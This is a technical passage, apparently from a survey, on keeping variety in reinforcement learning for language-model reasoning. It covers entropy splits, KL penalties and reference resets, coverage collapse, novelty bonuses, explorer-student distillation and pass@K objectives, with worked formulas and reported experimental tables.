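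The logged average over tokens splits in a similar way, without the H(R) term. Yu and colleagues found higher token entropy in failed answers than in successful ones for all 12 trained models. Because failed answers might come from harder questions, the researchers also compared failed and successful answers to the same questions, using 40 to 57 questions per model. The difference remained for all 12 models and was statistically clear for 10. A method that raises average entropy may therefore preserve uncertainty mainly in failed answers.

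### Variety of solution strategies

Successful answers can also differ in wording without differing in method. Yu and colleagues therefore group correct answers with valid reasoning by their solution strategy Z, and split their entropy again:

H(Y) = H(Z) + average of H(Y | Z)

The first term measures variety between strategies, and the second measures variety within each one. The effective number of strategies is e^H(Z). It is 4 when four strategies are equally common. If one has a probability of 85% and the others 5% each, it is 1.8, although all four still exist.

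The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, pass@64 on MATH-500, and the effective number of strategies as a percentage of its value before training.

| Training | Accuracy, 3B | pass@64, 3B | Strategies kept, 3B | Accuracy, 7B | pass@64, 7B | Strategies kept, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 92.8 | 100 | 19.5 | 94.8 | 100 |
| GRPO | 24.4 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 31.7 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
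| *DAPO* | 24.4 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 33.4 | 92.6 | 88.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 27.8 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 28.6 | | 93.5 |
| KL-Cov | 23.4 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 35.7 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
| EP-GRPO | 22.8 | 93.2 | 99.9 | 31.0 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| GTPO | 24.0 | 85.6 | 83.7 | 31.4 | 89.6 | 85.9 |

Training reduced the variety of strategies in every model. GTPO, the objective with almost no entropy, reduced it the most and had the lowest pass@64 at both model sizes, although its accuracy was ordinary. Across objectives, the rank correlation between strategies kept and pass@64 was 0.81 for the smaller model and 1.00 for the larger one. Yu and colleagues call these correlations exploratory because they are based on six and five models, respectively. The strategy counts are also somewhat uncertain because a language model judged whether the reasoning was valid.

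The 7-billion-parameter Clip-Cov entries come from a checkpoint saved before the run failed. At step 3,600, the model solved 60.8% of the MATH-500 problems (the paper's results table gives 72.8%). It solved 0.2% 400 steps later, and its accuracy stayed near zero for the rest of the run. The model's answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every answer in a group failed, the advantages were zero. Clip-Cov's scores are multiples of the advantages, so they were zero too, and neither the reward nor the entropy control could help the model recover. Someone monitoring only entropy would have missed this problem, which was visible in answer length and reward variance.

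Yu and colleagues trained each combination of objective and model size only once, so the single failure does not show how often Clip-Cov fails. Both models came from the Qwen2.5 family. At 3 billion parameters, Clip-Cov's lead over GRPO comes largely from solving two more problems on the 2024 AIME, one more on the 2025 AIME and three more on the AMC. Another random seed could change accuracy rankings based on such small differences, so the lack of a stable ranking by entropy may partly reflect noise. Larger models and repeated runs could reveal a relation that these experiments were too small to detect.

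## KL penalties and resetting the reference model

Where an entropy bonus favours equal probabilities, a KL penalty favours those of the reference policy, so tokens that the reference almost never produces stay rare. For a single prompt with complete answers y, the learner maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − λ KL(π‖π_ref)

where r(y) is the reward and λ is the KL weight. At the maximum, r(y) − λ log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] must be the same for every answer, by the argument used earlier for entropy. The best policy is therefore

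π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. If one answer's reward is λ higher than another's, its odds against that answer are about 2.7 times what they were under the reference. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference as a prior belief that the reward updates. They point out that maximising reward alone turns a language model into a degenerate distribution.

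### What the penalty protects and preserves

The penalty helps a model keep abilities that the reward does not measure, such as writing coherent text. It also limits the damage from a faulty reward. Long training against a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, can produce answers that the network overrates. Suppose a reward model gives 2 to a nonsensical answer and 1 to all others, and the reference model produces the nonsense once in a million attempts. The best policy produces it 2.2% of the time with λ = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time with λ = 0.05.

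The penalty also preserves the reference model's relative probabilities for answers that earn the same reward, because exp(r/λ) multiplies them all by the same factor. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) stress in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this holds for every KL weight. RLVR usually gives all correct answers the same reward, so under its objective a correct answer that the reference gives 99 times as often as another remains 99 times as likely.

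The variety the penalty keeps therefore depends on the reference model. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares a KL penalty with replay, which rehearses correct solutions found during training, on a half-billion-parameter model. In a meal-planning task where the initial model already gave varied answers, a KL weight of 0.3 led to a diversity score of 0.93 and a pass@8 of 82.5%, compared with 0.56 and 79.7% for replay. In a mathematics task, the same weight kept diversity slightly higher than replay did, but pass@8 was 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for replay. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) likewise concludes that the penalty helps when the base model is capable and can block learning when the base model is weak.

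### A better answer that the reference rarely gives

Suppose the reference gives 99% of its probability to an answer worth 0.9 and 1% to one worth 1.0. The odds of the better answer under the best policy are

(0.01/0.99) · exp(0.1/λ)

The better answer becomes more likely than the other only if these odds exceed 1, which requires λ below 0.1/log 99, or about 0.022. With λ = 0.1, its probability rises only from 1% to 2.7%.

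Instead of lowering λ, the learner can solve the problem repeatedly, each time using the policy it has just found as the new reference. Every solution multiplies the odds by another factor of e:

| Solutions with λ = 0.1 | Probability of the better answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 6.9% |
| 3 | 16.9% |
| 4 | 35.5% |
| 5 | 60.0% |
| 10 | 99.6% |

This procedure is policy mirror descent. After T exact solutions with a KL weight of λ, the policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(T r(y)/λ), the same as after a single solution with a weight of λ/T, so five solutions with a weight of 0.1 give the same policy as one with a weight of 0.02. With exact solutions there would be no reason to prefer either route, but they differ in how difficult they are to optimise with gradient ascent.

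### Coverage collapse

In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang and colleagues study whether a learner can make good use of a base model with good coverage, meaning one that needs few attempts on average to produce an optimal answer. Sampling repeatedly from the base model and keeping the best answer takes a number of attempts roughly proportional to that average. They prove that policy-gradient training can need exponentially more steps.

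The proof uses one prompt and a required accuracy ε of at most 1/64. The base model gives probability 1/6 to an answer with reward 1 and probability 1/3 to an answer with reward 1 − 3ε. At least 1/ε answers with reward 0 share the remaining probability equally. Sampling the optimal answer from the base model therefore takes six attempts on average. The learner follows exact gradients with a separate parameter for each answer and a step size α of at most 0.2.

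As in the three-action example, the second-best answer at first crowds out the best one. Expected reward rises at every step of this phase while the best answer becomes rarer. At some point the expected number of attempts reaches between 1/7 and 3 times exp(1/(4√ε)). The number of steps before the policy is within ε of the optimum, and stays there, is at least

exp(1/(4√ε)) / (630 α√ε)

For ε = 0.0001 and α = 0.2, the best answer's probability falls below one in ten billion, and training takes at least 57 billion steps.

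A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent this collapse. To end within ε of the optimum, the learner needs a KL weight of at most about 2.2ε (0.00022 here), because a stronger penalty would keep the final policy too close to the base model. At that weight, a millionfold fall in an answer's probability raises its effective reward by only 0.003, so the penalty becomes significant only after the best answer has become extremely rare.

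The worst case takes many steps but loses almost no reward, because the policy is stuck on a second-best answer worth 0.9997. With ε = 0.01, the formula's lower bound is less than one step, which is too low to be useful. Huang and colleagues show a larger loss in a modified problem, where the second-best answer is worth 0.8 and the best one starts with probability 1/16. Policy gradient with a fixed reference took 7,364 steps to reach a reward of 0.99, after a long plateau.

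### How resets preserve coverage

If the learner resets the reference to its latest policy, it can use a strong penalty without staying near the base model. An exact solution never makes the optimal answers rarer, because it multiplies their odds against every inferior answer by a factor greater than 1. Huang and colleagues show that after T exact solutions the shortfall in reward is at most

λ log(C)/T

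where C is the base model's coverage. In the two-answer example, C is about 100, so the limit after five solutions is 0.092. The actual shortfall is 0.04.

A real learner solves each problem only approximately. Their method, approximate policy mirror descent, repeats these steps:

1. Set the reference to the current policy.
2. Take several gradient steps on reward minus a KL penalty towards that reference.
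3. Use the resulting policy as the starting point for the next round.

A strong penalty keeps the policy in a region where the gradient does not vanish, which makes each round easy to optimise. If every round ends close enough to its exact solution, the final shortfall is at most λ log(2C)/T. For most prompts (at least 79% when T = 100), every policy along the way also produces optimal answers at least half as often as the base model. The required accuracy is high, since with C = 6 and T = 100 each round's KL divergence from its exact solution must be below about 0.00000005.

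In the modified problem with exact gradients, the learner reached a reward of 0.99 in 2,911 steps when it reset the reference every 100 steps, and in 520 when it reset every 10.

The theory covers simplified forms of several practical algorithms:

| Algorithm | How it stays near the latest policy | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| PPO or GRPO without clipping | Explicit KL penalty | Samples and gradient steps |
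| PPO or GRPO with clipping | Explicit KL penalty, plus limits on probability ratios | Samples, if the learner solves each round accurately |
| Method used for the Kimi models | Squared loss on log-probability ratios | Samples and gradient steps |
| Rebel, with both answers from the latest policy | Squared loss on pairs of answers | Samples and gradient steps |

The squared-loss methods rearrange the formula for the best policy. For the Kimi language models, the learner minimises the average of

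[λ log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − (r(y) − r̄)]²

where π_t is the latest policy and r̄ is its mean reward. An exact version would subtract λ log Z instead of r̄. As *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) indicates in its title, the substitution itself regularises the policy. Huang and colleagues show that it adds a further pull towards π_t, and they compensate for the resulting error with a larger λ.

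The guarantees for gradient steps assume that each answer has a fixed list of features, and that its reward and logit are both weighted sums of those features. This resembles training only the last layer of a network. The guarantee with clipping allows other kinds of policy, but does not show that gradient ascent can solve each round. The analysis treats a complete answer as one action, so it leaves out token-by-token generation and multi-turn tasks. The guarantees do not cover plain GRPO, GRPO with a fixed reference, or methods without a KL penalty.

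### Resets in prolonged training

Engineers were resetting reference models before this theory appeared. ProRL (2025), a recipe for long reinforcement learning runs, did so because training stalled. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), whose later versions cover ProRL, the accumulated divergence from a fixed reference dominates the objective after a few hundred steps and suppresses useful updates. ProRL therefore periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and clears the optimiser's memory of past gradients.

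*Scaling Up RL*, by an overlapping team, describes such a procedure in detail. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in eight successive runs, using about 16,000 GPU hours and a KL weight of 0.0001. They reset the reference model when validation scores fell or stopped improving. When they extended the first run without a reset, the model's score on programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, the model kept improving in a second run with the same settings.

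Over the whole procedure, pass@1 rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 13.9 in programming, and the average score on logic puzzles rose by 54.8 points. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the required answer format. Besides the resets, the team made many other changes between runs, including adding instruction-following data, penalising answers that did not end properly, changing the number of answers per prompt and doubling the length limit. Even comparing the first two runs does not separate the effect of replacing the reference model from the effect of clearing the optimiser's state.

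These results give little direct support to the coverage theorem. The team did not measure whether optimal answers had become rarer before a reset, and their KL weight was far smaller than the theory's penalties, which are on the scale of the rewards. The experiments support the narrower claim that a stalled run can make progress again after a reset.

Other systems move the reference on different schedules. Huang and colleagues note that *DeepSeekMath* resets it when retraining the reward model, while another method uses a running average of the policy's parameters as the reference. KL-Cov, described earlier, penalises movement from the latest batch's policy only for selected tokens.

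### What a moving reference gives up

Resetting the reference model limits how much the policy changes in each round but not how much it changes in total. In the example with a faulty reward model, solving the KL-penalised problem once at λ = 0.1 gives the nonsensical answer a probability of 2.2%. Solving it again with the resulting policy as the reference raises that probability to 99.8%. Training amplifies errors in the reward as readily as real improvements, so resets are safest when the reward is reliable. Retraining the reward model at each reset, as in *DeepSeekMath*, gives the designer a chance to correct such errors.

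Resetting the reference also removes the pull back towards the original model's variety of answers. Suppose two correct answers begin at 50% each and sampling noise moves them to 80% and 20%. A penalty towards the original model favours a return to equal probabilities. If the learner resets the reference now, the new penalty favours keeping the 80/20 split. Coverage is the total probability of all optimal answers, so it does not measure this loss of variety, and a policy that always gives the same correct answer can have perfect coverage.

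### Whether the direction of the divergence matters

The penalty used so far, KL(π‖π_ref), is called the reverse KL. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), is

Σ π_ref(y) log[π_ref(y)/π(y)]

Forward KL becomes very large if the policy almost never gives an answer that the reference model gives often. Many researchers describe forward KL as covering all the groups of good answers, and reverse KL as mode-seeking, because it allows a policy to concentrate on one group. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity in RLVR to this mode-seeking property.

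GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this explanation. A policy flexible enough to match its target can reach it by minimising either divergence, so whether the policy has several peaks depends on whether the target does. The choice of divergence affects the result when the policy is too simple to match the target. For example, a single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks settles on one peak under reverse KL and stretches over both under forward KL. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the case in which the model cannot represent the target, and finds that a small KL weight drives the model towards a few answers. How far this applies to large language models depends on how closely they can match their targets.

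Changing the direction of the penalty also changes the target. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy under a forward penalty is

π(y) = λ π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. Applied to the two-answer example, the two formulas give the better answer these probabilities:

| KL weight | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
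| 0.1 | 2.7% | 10% |
| 0.02 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 90% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | 99% |

With a small KL weight, the forward KL penalty keeps a slightly worse answer in use, while the reverse penalty almost eliminates it. Neither changes the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) also argues that neither penalty prevents RLVR from collapsing onto one strategy.

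Experiments have given conflicting results about which direction of KL works better. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write database queries. They compared reverse KL with forward KL and with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions are from their average. The table gives percentages on BIRD (a benchmark related to the training data), Spider (a less similar one) and mathematics (which the training did not cover). Greedy accuracy is measured by choosing the most likely token at every step.

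| Training | BIRD, greedy | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL, mastered problems | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon, mastered problems | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |
| Jensen–Shannon, all problems | 57.4 | 76.6 | 90.3 | |

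Reverse and forward KL did about equally well on BIRD, but forward KL preserved far more ability on the other tasks. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of KL direction. Li and colleagues applied their penalties mainly to problems that the initial model solved in at least six of eight attempts, using correct answers stored before training. The model thus trained on its old solutions to these problems while exploring freely on harder ones. Extending the Jensen–Shannon penalty to all problems gave the highest pass@16 but lowered greedy accuracy below GRPO's.

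*ARMOR* (2026) provides more direct evidence that reverse KL can stay low even when a model loses variety. Raising the KL weight sharply reduced the reverse divergence from the reference, but the forward divergence stayed much larger, a sign that the model had dropped answers the reference would give. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), however, reverse KL worked better for mathematics, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that forward KL worked better when the reference was built heuristically from the current policy, because reverse KL forced the model to imitate an imperfect reference too closely.

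GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. Among answers whose reward reaches a chosen threshold, their method picks the one most likely under the reference, z, as an anchor. It then gives every other good answer y the reward

r(z) + λ[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

If two correct answers each have a reward of 1 and the reference model gives them probabilities of 99% and 1%, then with λ = 0.1 the rarer answer's reward rises to 1.46. Under a reverse KL penalty, this extra reward exactly cancels the reference model's bias toward the common answer, so the best policy gives each answer a probability of one half.

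In one test, a 3-billion-parameter model earned a reward for printing either 1 or 2. With ordinary KL penalties, all but one run collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. The exact optimum would have kept the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so training must have caused part of the collapse, unless the starting model almost never printed 2. With the modified reward, many runs printed the two numbers about equally often.

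## Novelty bonuses in language-model training

An entropy bonus rewards a language model for spreading its probability over more outputs, regardless of their quality. A novelty bonus instead rewards a particular answer for differing from other answers, so the designer has to decide which differences count. Suppose a model solves a quadratic equation three times. It factorises, factorises again in different words, and then completes the square, reaching the same final answer each time. A bonus based on final answers gives all three solutions the same score. A bonus based on wording may reward the second almost as much as the third, although only the third uses a new method.

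### Measuring novelty in text

The simplest measure of novelty is how rare the final answer is. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-Based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, adapt the count bonus for bandits to final answers. The bonus for an answer shrinks the more often the model has given it, which discourages the model from repeating wrong answers. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, point out that this approach suits only problems with a small, discrete set of possible outcomes.

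Counting whole chains of reasoning is harder. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) tried this with hash codes in *CDE*, but most answers fell into the same or neighbouring groups, so the counts were little help in identifying new reasoning.

Tuyls and colleagues compute a bonus from the model's hidden states, the vectors that its layers produce as it processes text. They average the last layer's vectors over an answer, compress the result to 32 or 128 numbers with a random projection, and apply the elliptical bonus described earlier. The sum in that bonus covers only the current GRPO group, so an answer gets a larger bonus if its vector points in a direction that the group's other vectors don't cover, even if the model gave the same answer in an earlier batch.

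Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, apply random network distillation (RND) to hidden states. They take an answer's average hidden state at layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model, then average the RND prediction error over the three layers. The hidden states come from the model being trained, so the bonus for the same solution can change as the model changes.

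The model's own probabilities provide a measure that needs no extra network. Dai and colleagues use the average surprisal of an answer's T tokens,

b = −(1/T) Σ log π(token)

which is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity. If every token had a probability of 90%, the bonus would be 0.11, and at 60% it would be 0.51. An entropy bonus at a given position is the same whichever token the model picks, whereas this bonus depends on what the model actually wrote. For PPO, Dai and colleagues also tried a bonus for disagreement between several value estimates, each trained on a different sample of the data.

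Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, measure each token's surprisal under a frozen copy of the starting model and average it over only the 100 most surprising tokens in each answer. The answers run to about 25,000 tokens, most of them predictable, so an average over all tokens hardly differs between answers. Across answers to the same puzzle, the all-token average had a standard deviation of 0.024 nats, compared with 0.276 for the top-100 average.

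The choice of novelty measure affects results. In *ExTra*, Hu and colleagues compared their usual measure, the similarity between numerical summaries of the text, with two others. Average pass@16 was 73.2% with their usual measure, 68.2% with a bonus for new four-token sequences and 67.9% with a bonus based on the policy's surprisal. The differences in pass@1 were smaller (52.0%, 51.0% and 49.4%). Hu and colleagues suggest that a model can earn a bonus for new wording by paraphrasing a solution it already has.

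Tuyls and colleagues first tested hidden-state novelty without training a model on it. They sampled thousands of answers per problem, repeatedly picked the one most unlike those already picked, and counted how many they had to check before finding a correct one. For most models and tasks, this took fewer checks than picking at random. For the weakest models, it took as many checks or more. The method also didn't help with answers sampled at high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Tuyls and colleagues suspect such answers are often incoherent, so they look novel without being correct.

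### Correctness gates, caps and stable targets

Incoherent novelty is a greater danger in training, because the model can learn to produce it. Punjwani and Goldblum found that training became unstable when they gave the bonus to every answer, since the model could raise its reward by writing novel nonsense. They therefore give it only to correct answers. If correct answers earn +1 and wrong ones −1, a bonus of 3 would raise a wrong answer's reward to +2, above that of a correct answer with no bonus.

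The gate also removes the bonus on the hardest problems. If all the answers in a GRPO group are wrong, they all get a bonus of zero. For these problems, Hu and colleagues select the partial solution with the lowest average token entropy from the failed attempts, and have the model continue from it in a later batch. In a test on 600 partial solutions, low entropy predicted success only moderately, with a within-problem rank correlation of −0.23 between entropy and the success rate of continuations.

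Bonuses for rare final answers work poorly when only correct attempts can receive them. If a problem has one correct answer, all correct attempts receive the same bonus, and GRPO's normalisation cancels it if it is added to the reward beforehand. To have any effect in that case, the bonus must also go to wrong answers.

Tuyls and colleagues also give a bonus to some wrong answers, but it is at most 0.01, compared with a reward of 1 for correctness. They withhold it when every answer in the group is wrong, because giving it there hurt performance. This is probably because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, as described earlier, which magnifies even tiny bonuses when the task rewards in a group are equal, so limiting the raw bonus does not always limit its effect on the update.

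Dai and colleagues use a cap that depends on the task reward r:

r + ω · min(|r|/κ, αb)

ω is the bonus weight, κ sets the cap and α scales the surprisal. With ω = 1 and κ = 4, a correct answer worth 1 can rise to at most 1.25, and a wrong one worth −1 to at most −0.75. If wrong answers were worth 0, their cap would also be 0, so only correct answers could receive a bonus. Dai and colleagues want wrong answers to receive some bonus so that confident mistakes end up with the lowest reward. Under plain GRPO, the model began with lower perplexity on correct answers than on wrong ones, but this gap disappeared during training, whereas it remained with the bonus.

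Novelty can be measured against the current policy or a frozen model. With the current policy, a method stops receiving a bonus once the model uses it often. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that this weakens the reward for variety, so they use a frozen model. They compare surprisal only among correct answers to the same problem, express it in standard deviations from the mean, clip it to between −2 and 2, and multiply by 0.1. This limits the bonus to 20% of the main reward. But dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the differences. If only two answers are correct, they receive equal and opposite bonuses whether their surprisal differs a lot or a little.

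A frozen standard also means that the bonus does not fade by itself. Dai and colleagues' experiments suggest that fading improves accuracy, at least for their bonus. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 48.2% both with plain GRPO and with a constant bonus weight. Accuracy was 48.7% with a linear decline in the weight, 49.7% with a cosine-shaped decline, and 50.6% when the weight stayed high at first and then dropped abruptly.

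### Results when the trained model receives the bonus

The table compares runs with and without a bonus. The first four rows give averages over several mathematics benchmarks, except the pass@16 figure in the first row, which covers only AIME 2024. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that works with the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens.

| Bonus | Model and training data | Baseline | pass@1 | pass@k |
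|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own surprisal (Dai and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | GRPO | 48.2 → 50.6 | k = 16: 41.9 → 48.5 |
| Text similarity (Hu and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | GRPO | 47.1 → 51.1 | k = 16: 66.4 → 70.6 |
| The same, with continued partial solutions | Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | GRPO | 47.1 → 52.0 | k = 16: 66.4 → 73.2 |
| The same, with continued partial solutions | Nemotron-1.5B, mathematics | GRPO | 57.9 → 58.9 | k = 16: 77.2 → 79.8 |
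| Surprisal under a frozen model (Maniparambil and colleagues) | OLMo3-7B, logic puzzles | GSPO | 2.8 → 3.2 | k = 32: 29.0 → 36.0 |

Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,096 mathematics problems. On AIME 2024, the model trained with their hidden-state bonus solved as many problems with 80 attempts at each as the model trained with GRPO alone did with 256. When allowed many attempts, the GRPO model solved fewer problems than the untrained model, while the model trained with the bonus solved at least as many. These results are averages over three training runs, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and Tuyls and colleagues also used it to choose which checkpoint to evaluate. On another dataset, each training step took about 1.37 times as long with the bonus.

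Maniparambil and colleagues trained on logic puzzles and tested on the hard problems of OlymMATH, a competition mathematics benchmark. The gain in the table comes from 16 problems that only the model with the bonus solved, against 9 that only the model without it solved. If neither model had an advantage, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The checkpoint they report is also the one that did best in mathematics. On the training puzzles, the bonus raised accuracy on two types but lowered it on the others, from 79.5% to 46.0% in one case. In earlier, smaller trials, this bonus and an entropy bonus both reached a pass@32 of 28%, but the run with the entropy bonus soon got worse.

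Bonuses have shown less benefit for agents that use tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to answer questions by searching a small collection of paragraphs. One version received an extra reward of 0.1 when it retrieved a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, this version solved 78% within 64 attempts, compared with 81% for the version trained with task reward alone.

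A technical fault stopped the bonus run after 700 of 1,000 steps, so Zhai and colleagues call the comparison indicative. The plain version also scored 78% at step 850. The task left little for a bonus to add, because each question had only ten paragraphs and the untrained model already tried about 40 different search sequences in 64 attempts.

### Separate explorers and students

Punjwani and Goldblum found that even a gated bonus can harm the model that receives it. Their remedy, Exploration-Distillation or ExpDis, resembles the earlier methods that separate an exploring policy from an exploiting one, but passes only selected answers between them:

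1. Train one or more explorers from the current model, using DAPO with a gated RND bonus.
2. Collect their answers and discard any that are wrong, too long or repetitive. Keep the shortest remaining answer to each problem, up to 500 in total.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the current model, the student, to imitate these answers.
4. Train the student with DAPO on correctness alone.
5. Start the next round from the student.

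All methods received the same amount of reinforcement learning. The DAPO baseline made 300 updates, each on 16 answers to each of 4 problems, for a total of 19,200 answers. ExpDis split its 300 updates between the explorers, which made 200, and the student, which made 100. With three explorers in each of four rounds, each explorer made 16 or 17 updates per round and the student made 25. The imitation step was additional but short, with two passes over at most 500 answers per round.

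The table gives average percentages over five mathematics benchmarks. The bonus weight was 0.5 in a single round and fell from 0.75 to 0.25 over four rounds.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B, pass@1 | pass@64 | Qwen3-4B, pass@1 | pass@64 | Ministral-3-3B, pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 73.8 | 61.1 | 79.9 | 28.0 | 56.5 |
| DAPO | 45.6 | 74.6 | 62.6 | 81.1 | 29.6 | 60.1 |
| DAPO with the bonus | 45.1 | 74.4 | 62.2 | 80.8 | 29.2 | 59.2 |
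| DAPO, four times the updates | 47.3 | 76.2 | 63.6 | 82.8 | 30.9 | 62.4 |
| ExpDis, one round | 48.9 | 77.8 | 64.7 | 84.5 | 32.2 | 64.6 |
| ExpDis, several rounds | 51.8 | 83.0 | 66.5 | 87.6 | 34.8 | 72.6 |

Adding the bonus directly to the reward slightly lowered DAPO's mathematical accuracy on all three models, though they remained better than before training. It also pushed scores on tests of general knowledge, logic and instruction following modestly below those of the untrained model. Punjwani and Goldblum explain that a reward for mathematics does not measure damage to other abilities, so further training does not repair it. ExpDis avoided the losses because the student never received the bonus and learned only from filtered answers.

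The experiments used bonus weights from 0.25 to 2. Over three runs with different random seeds, the direct bonus reduced average mathematical accuracy. With ExpDis, the student did best when the explorer's weight was about 0.5, and it still beat the untrained model when the weight was 2.

A large bonus weight makes an explorer's final answers much more varied. In 64 attempts at an AIME problem, the smaller Qwen model gave 8.5 different answers on average after DAPO and 9.4 with the direct bonus. Explorers gave 11.6 at a weight of 0.25 and 23.6 at a weight of 2. Each problem has only one correct answer, so almost all of these different answers are wrong. The gate gives wrong answers no bonus, but the same parameters produce correct and wrong answers, so rewarding unusual correct solutions can also make mistakes more varied. The students of the explorers with weights of 0.25 and 2 gave 9.6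 and 7.9 different answers, respectively.

Both the filter and the student's own reinforcement learning were necessary to improve on DAPO. On AIME 2024, DAPO alone scored 50.1% and the full procedure scored 52.8%. A student that imitated unfiltered answers and then trained with DAPO scored 49.8%, as did one that imitated filtered answers without further training.

The contribution of the novelty bonus itself is less clear. Replacing RND with an elliptical bonus or with the distance to similar earlier answers lowered average accuracy by at most 1.6 points, and both versions still beat DAPO. The reported explorer weights start at 0.25, so the results don't show how well the same filtering and imitation would work with explorers that received no bonus. The student's reinforcement learning also used a fifth of the baseline's learning rate.

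### Rewarding a set of answers

The objective can also encourage variety without measuring novelty. Pass@K training rewards a model if at least one of K answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the objective is 1 − (1 − p)^K and its gradient is

K(1 − p)^(K−1) · ∇p

where ∇p is the gradient for ordinary accuracy. With K = 8, the multiplier is 7.5 for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time. Training thus moves its effort from problems that the model already solves to those it rarely solves.

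For a single problem, the pass@K gradient points in the same direction as the ordinary training gradient, so it gives no preference to a second correct method. Pass@K favours variety when problems need different strategies and the model cannot tell which one a problem needs. Suppose one strategy works on 60% of problems and another on the remaining 40%. To maximise pass@1, the model should always use the first, which solves 60%. To maximise pass@8, it should use the first 51% of the time and the second otherwise, which solves 99.6% of problems within eight attempts but only 50% on a single attempt.

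*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) shows how to divide credit among a group of answers. Each answer's credit is the average best reward over all sets of K answers from the group that include it, minus the average best reward over all sets of K that don't. The table gives the results for a group of eight with K = 4, alongside GRPO's advantages.

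| Correct answers in the group | Pass@4 advantage, correct | Pass@4 advantage, wrong | GRPO advantage, correct | GRPO advantage, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.14 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 | −1.29 |

With five correct answers, every set of four contains at least one, so the update stops reinforcing answers to a problem the model can already solve within four attempts.

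These advantages always sum to zero within a group, whereas an earlier estimator, PKPO, never gives a negative advantage. On a 3-billion-parameter model, this reduced the variance of the gradient by 77.4% on average. Across five mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 was 2.4% higher than with PKPO on that model and 5.2% higher on a 7-billion-parameter model.

Pass@K training needs neither a bonus weight nor a definition of novelty, though the designer still has to choose K. Like a gated bonus, it doesn't help when every answer in the group is wrong. Some set-based methods also reward differences between answers directly. Tuyls and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues that adds a term for the volume that a group's answers span in the space of hidden states. Two nearly identical answers span almost no volume, so the term rewards the group for covering several directions.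 This method again depends on how well the hidden states capture differences in reasoning.

### New solutions or preserved ones

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably (sharpening). The usual test is whether the trained model solves problems that the original model fails in all k attempts, for large k. But failing every attempt does not prove that a model lacks the ability. A model that solves a problem in one of every thousand attempts on average will fail all of 256 attempts 77% of the time. If training then raised its success rate to 5%, it would appear to have added a new ability, because at least one of 256 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

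A gated bonus can reward a solution only after the model has produced it, so its direct effect is to keep rare correct solutions from disappearing and make them more common. This can still lead to new solutions over time, because a once-rare method can become a starting point for others.

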